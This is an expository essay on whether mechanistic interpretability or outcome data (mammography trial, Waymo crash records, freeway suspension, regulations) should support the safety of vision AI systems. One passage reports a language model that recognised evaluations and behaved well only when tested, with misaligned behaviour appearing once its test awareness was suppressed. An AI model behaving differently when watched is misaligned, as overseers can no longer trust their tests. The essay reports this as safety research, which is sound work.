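| Panda and colleagues | Activations change when an object disappears | Images only | Not tested | No | No |
| Gagvani and colleagues | Features follow the route command and speed | Images and features | Error 3.44% lower, compared with 2.86% for the best control | No | No |
| Motzkus and Bernhard | Features follow cars ahead | Features and camera inputs | Not established | Short simulation only | No |
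| Tao and colleagues | Blocks follow roads and vehicles | Blocks | Not tested | Short simulation without replanning | No |

Motzkus and Bernhard call their improvement "closed-loop behavior", but they also describe NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark. None of the studies tested an edit over a whole drive. Road records such as Waymo's cover complete vehicles, so they can't show whether any of these edits would help.

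Research on robot arms has gone further than the driving studies by including feedback, in which the robot's actions change what its camera sees next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identified internal directions related to speed and movement in two VLA models, and used them to change behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang studied three robot models over more than 25,000 episodes.

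Work on robots also suggests that some features in driving models may reflect memorised recordings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found SAE features for general movements, but also features for particular memorised training episodes. They report that fine-tuning on small datasets increased this memorisation, while larger datasets encouraged general features. NAVSIM contains many images from the same drives, and Motzkus and Bernhard suspected that some of their SAEs had learned to recognise individual recordings. A feature that seems to mean "car ahead at an intersection" might therefore respond to one particular intersection. Researchers could check this by testing the feature on drives from another city.

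## Records from real use, safety standards and the dispute over interpretability

The studies of medical and driving models examined parts of a network using recordings, edited images or short simulations. Hospitals and regulators can instead count the outcomes when people use the whole system. This directly tests the fifth claim of reliability, a bound on serious failures, without requiring knowledge of the network's internals. The evidence is stronger when the count covers more cases and those cases closely resemble future use.

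### How many trials a bound needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 scans without a failure, a hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. A bound of one in a million needs three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. Even a perfect score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would give a bound of about 1 in 17,000.

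Trials are often not independent. Three million video frames might come from 1,000 drives of 3,000 frames each, and a model that misses a cyclist in one frame will probably miss the same cyclist in the next. A rough correction is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per drive and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in the same drive. With $\rho = 0.1$, the three million frames are worth about 10,000 independent trials, and the bound weakens from one in a million to about 1 in 3,300.

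Distribution shift is harder to correct for. If a share $w$ of future use takes place in conditions that the trials didn't include, the overall failure rate is

$$p_{\mathrm{use}} = (1-w)\,p_{\mathrm{tested}} + w\,p_{\mathrm{new}}$$

Suppose the system fails once in a million trials under the tested conditions and once in a thousand under new ones. If 1% of use is under the new conditions, the overall failure rate is about 11 times the tested rate. More trials under the old conditions would not reveal this. A software update causes a similar problem, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

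### A randomised trial in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

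| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, but they did not show that it was better.

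The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without. Together with the rates in the table, these imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and about 338 cancers detected at screening with AI and 262 without. With AI, screening found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the trial's follow-up ended, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial's sensitivity figures can't separate these cases.

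The benefit to radiologists' workload is clearer. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in screen reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The trial is strong evidence about one way of combining radiologists and software, because random assignment rules out most differences between the two groups of women. It doesn't give the software's own error rate. It also isn't evidence about ViTs, because it used Transpara, a commercial program whose developers have described it as based on convolutional networks. Measuring the effect of using those networks didn't require explaining how they recognise a tumour.

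### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes a comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Whoever was at fault, they were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 human drivers would have had. They were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 human drivers would have had.

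Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in three areas where its cars had none. The rule of three shows how much each of those clean records is worth:

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The bound is far below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of no serious crashes over the same distance.

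The size of the reduction depends on the comparison. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

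An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had broadly similar results. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, where the rate was higher than for human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and a different category of crash.

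As with the mammography trial, nobody can credit this record to a ViT or to an explanation of one. The crash comparison covers the whole car, and Waymo has described its software in general terms as a large model that combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. Neither shows how much any particular vision network contributes to safety.

### The freeway suspension

The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and a year later California stopped them.

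On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. As Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and called its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets but kept driving on city streets.

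Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would not have included it, however many miles the count covered. A driving system can have a good crash record on city streets and still have a dangerous fault in freeway construction zones, because the record doesn't cover those conditions or that kind of error.

Waymo also knew about the fault. It had paused freeway rides in May and reported to the federal government more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, then resumed the rides later in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice that Waymo submitted to the American road safety regulator, gives two possible causes, joined by "and/or": the car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might put too much weight on avoiding another hazard.

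The two causes need different repairs. Better recognition won't help a car that recognises the closure but drives into it to avoid something else. In software with separate modules for perception and planning, engineers could distinguish the causes by checking the perception module's output. An end-to-end model has no separate perception output, so they would have to look for information about the closure in its activations and test whether changing it altered the car's path. Patching can answer this kind of question, but the notice describes only the cars' behaviour, and Waymo has not published an explanation of what happened inside the software.

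### What the law and the standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and protect against attacks such as adversarial examples. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

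These articles could give a developer a reason to provide explanations, but they don't require mechanistic ones. A clear statement of what a score means and when it is unreliable might be enough. The requirements don't apply to medical devices yet. The Act's original text applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. The Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle approval rules.

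In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and consider how they will monitor performance after release. Such guidance is not binding. In separate guidance from December 2024, the FDA explained how manufacturers can get planned updates authorised in advance by specifying the changes and how they will test them. This partly addresses the problem that an update makes earlier trials less relevant.

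For road vehicles, the main texts are voluntary standards. ISO 21448, from June 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. A typical case is a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone. Developers who follow the standard must identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from the known ones, and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies the same kind of reasoning to AI components, with requirements for the training data, testing, monitoring and the argument that the component is safe.

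UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety of autonomous products as a whole. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe a particular design or a fixed set of road tests. It also calls for developers to monitor whether the argument's assumptions hold in use. An explanation of a network's internals can be part of the evidence, but none of these six texts requires one for approval.

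### Where a mechanistic finding could enter a safety case

Waymo says its safety case includes an explanation of the system, the methods and metrics used to validate it, and the test results. The company approves each software release separately and treats the crash comparison as a check on that process after the cars are on the road.

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a car won't enter a closed lane. That claim depends on narrower ones, for example that the model recognises cones at night and that its planner gives a lane closure priority over a slow vehicle ahead. Engineers normally support these claims with simulations, closed-course tests and driving records. A mechanistic finding could strengthen the argument in several places.

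The most realistic use of interpretability in a safety case is to help engineers choose tests. If ablation shows that the planner relies on the orange colour of cones, engineers can test it with faded cones, white barriers and orange lorries. The safety case then depends on the results of those tests, so the finding can be useful even if it is incomplete. A finding could also help after the model is updated. If the same attention heads still carry the same information about cones, engineers have some reason to think the old test results remain relevant, although backup heads and changed interactions make this a weak substitute for new tests.

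A developer could also use internal activations to trigger an alarm during driving. If the model makes one dangerous decision in a million, an alarm that catches 90% of them and goes off wrongly on 1% of safe decisions will produce about 11,000 false alarms for every real one. Cars could act on such an alarm only if false alarms did little harm.

An explanation could replace road evidence only if it covered every path through the model that could lead it to enter the lane, including paths through parts that nobody examined. The proofs that come closest to doing this work only on very small networks or for narrowly defined changes to an image.

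None of the medical or driving studies described earlier supplied evidence to a safety case for a system in use. The closest example involves a language model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found no misaligned behaviour. But the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted an internal direction that represented its awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The intervention improved a test that people were relying on, though it didn't explain the model as a whole. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers have to check that such a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the edit.

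Editing the internal features of a ViT that classifies scans could expose a weak test in a similar way, although the model has no comparable awareness of being tested. If suppressing the features for a hospital's markings greatly reduced the model's accuracy on an "external" dataset, a reviewer would have reason to suspect that the dataset contained the same shortcut.

### Why some researchers want explanations

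The best argument for mechanistic explanations starts from the rule of three. Tests can't cover every rare combination of circumstances, and the most serious failures may depend on combinations that nobody has thought to test. Finding a cause inside the model could take far fewer examples than waiting for the failure to occur. An engineer who discovers that a planner stops because of the car ahead, not the red light, can immediately test it at red lights with no car ahead. DeGrave and colleagues' work on COVID-19 also shows that external test data can contain the same shortcut as the training data, so passing the test may give false reassurance.

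This argument depends on how reliably the methods find causes that nobody knew about. In the medical studies, a search for shortcuts missed a timestamp that the researchers had planted. In artificial data, the features that SAEs missed were mostly rare. A method that overlooks rare causes has the same weakness as the tests it is meant to supplement. It could still be worth using if it misses different causes than the tests do, but showing that would require models with many planted faults and a count of the faults each method finds.

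### Why others put validation first

In medicine, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the opposing case in a 2021 *Lancet Digital Health* paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that current methods can't reliably justify an individual decision to a doctor or patient. A heatmap can highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess what the model responded to there, and people tend to assume the explanation they expect. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, but accepts that explanations can help developers troubleshoot and audit a model.

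Medicine already works this way in part. Researchers only partly understand how paracetamol works, but doctors prescribe it because trials have shown its effects. The Swedish trial supports AI-assisted screening in the same way, and a persuasive account of the software's features could not have replaced that trial.

Defenders of explanations can reply that the criticism is mainly of heatmaps, and that interventions on a model's internals can rule out some of the doctor's guesses. They can also point out that a model is always validated in a particular setting, and the results may not apply to a new scanner, a different population or an updated model. A hospital can't run a trial of 100,000 women after every change. Knowing what the model depends on would help it decide which changes matter. But this argument supports using explanations to plan validation, which is close to the role that Ghassemi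 and colleagues already allow them. The remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation should ever reassure someone when the relevant outcome data are missing.

### Judging interpretability by what it helps people do

Two leading research teams have recently moved towards a practical standard. Both work mainly on language models, so their experience is only indirect evidence about ViTs.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer their main goal. They now want to measure progress on "proxy tasks", which have a clear result and stand in for a problem that matters. Their main example of what went wrong is their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with few features, and concluded that they had learned little from this about whether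 SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tests, which showed, for instance, that they had been mostly wrong to predict that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data.

They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends collecting examples of it and trying the simplest method first. In the Claude experiment, the best method used a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The advice fits several results from vision, such as the finding that blurring text protected CLIP better than disabling its attention heads did.

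In December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is specific to language models. People monitor these models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing it down, so researchers need to inspect activations to see what the text leaves out. Image classifiers never produced written reasoning, so this loss does not affect them. The team's other reason, that investigators need to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after an incident, applies more readily to image classifiers.

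Critics think the practical standard could discourage the research that would eventually prove most useful. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans expected to work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to the DeepMind post, objects that comparisons with simpler methods favour whatever improves a score, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, which is that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do perfectly on a test and fail against real deception.

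These objections are stronger as arguments about what to fund than about what to trust. A laboratory can reasonably study a ViT's circuits for years without a practical result, as long as nobody cites the circuits as evidence that a product is safe. Such a claim is hard to support without a practical test, which can also test whether researchers understand the model. Before a planner drives through new construction zones, researchers could use its internals to predict which ones it will enter by mistake, and compare their predictions with those of engineers who know only its past behaviour. If the researchers' predictions are no better, their explanation has added nothing to the safety case for those roads.
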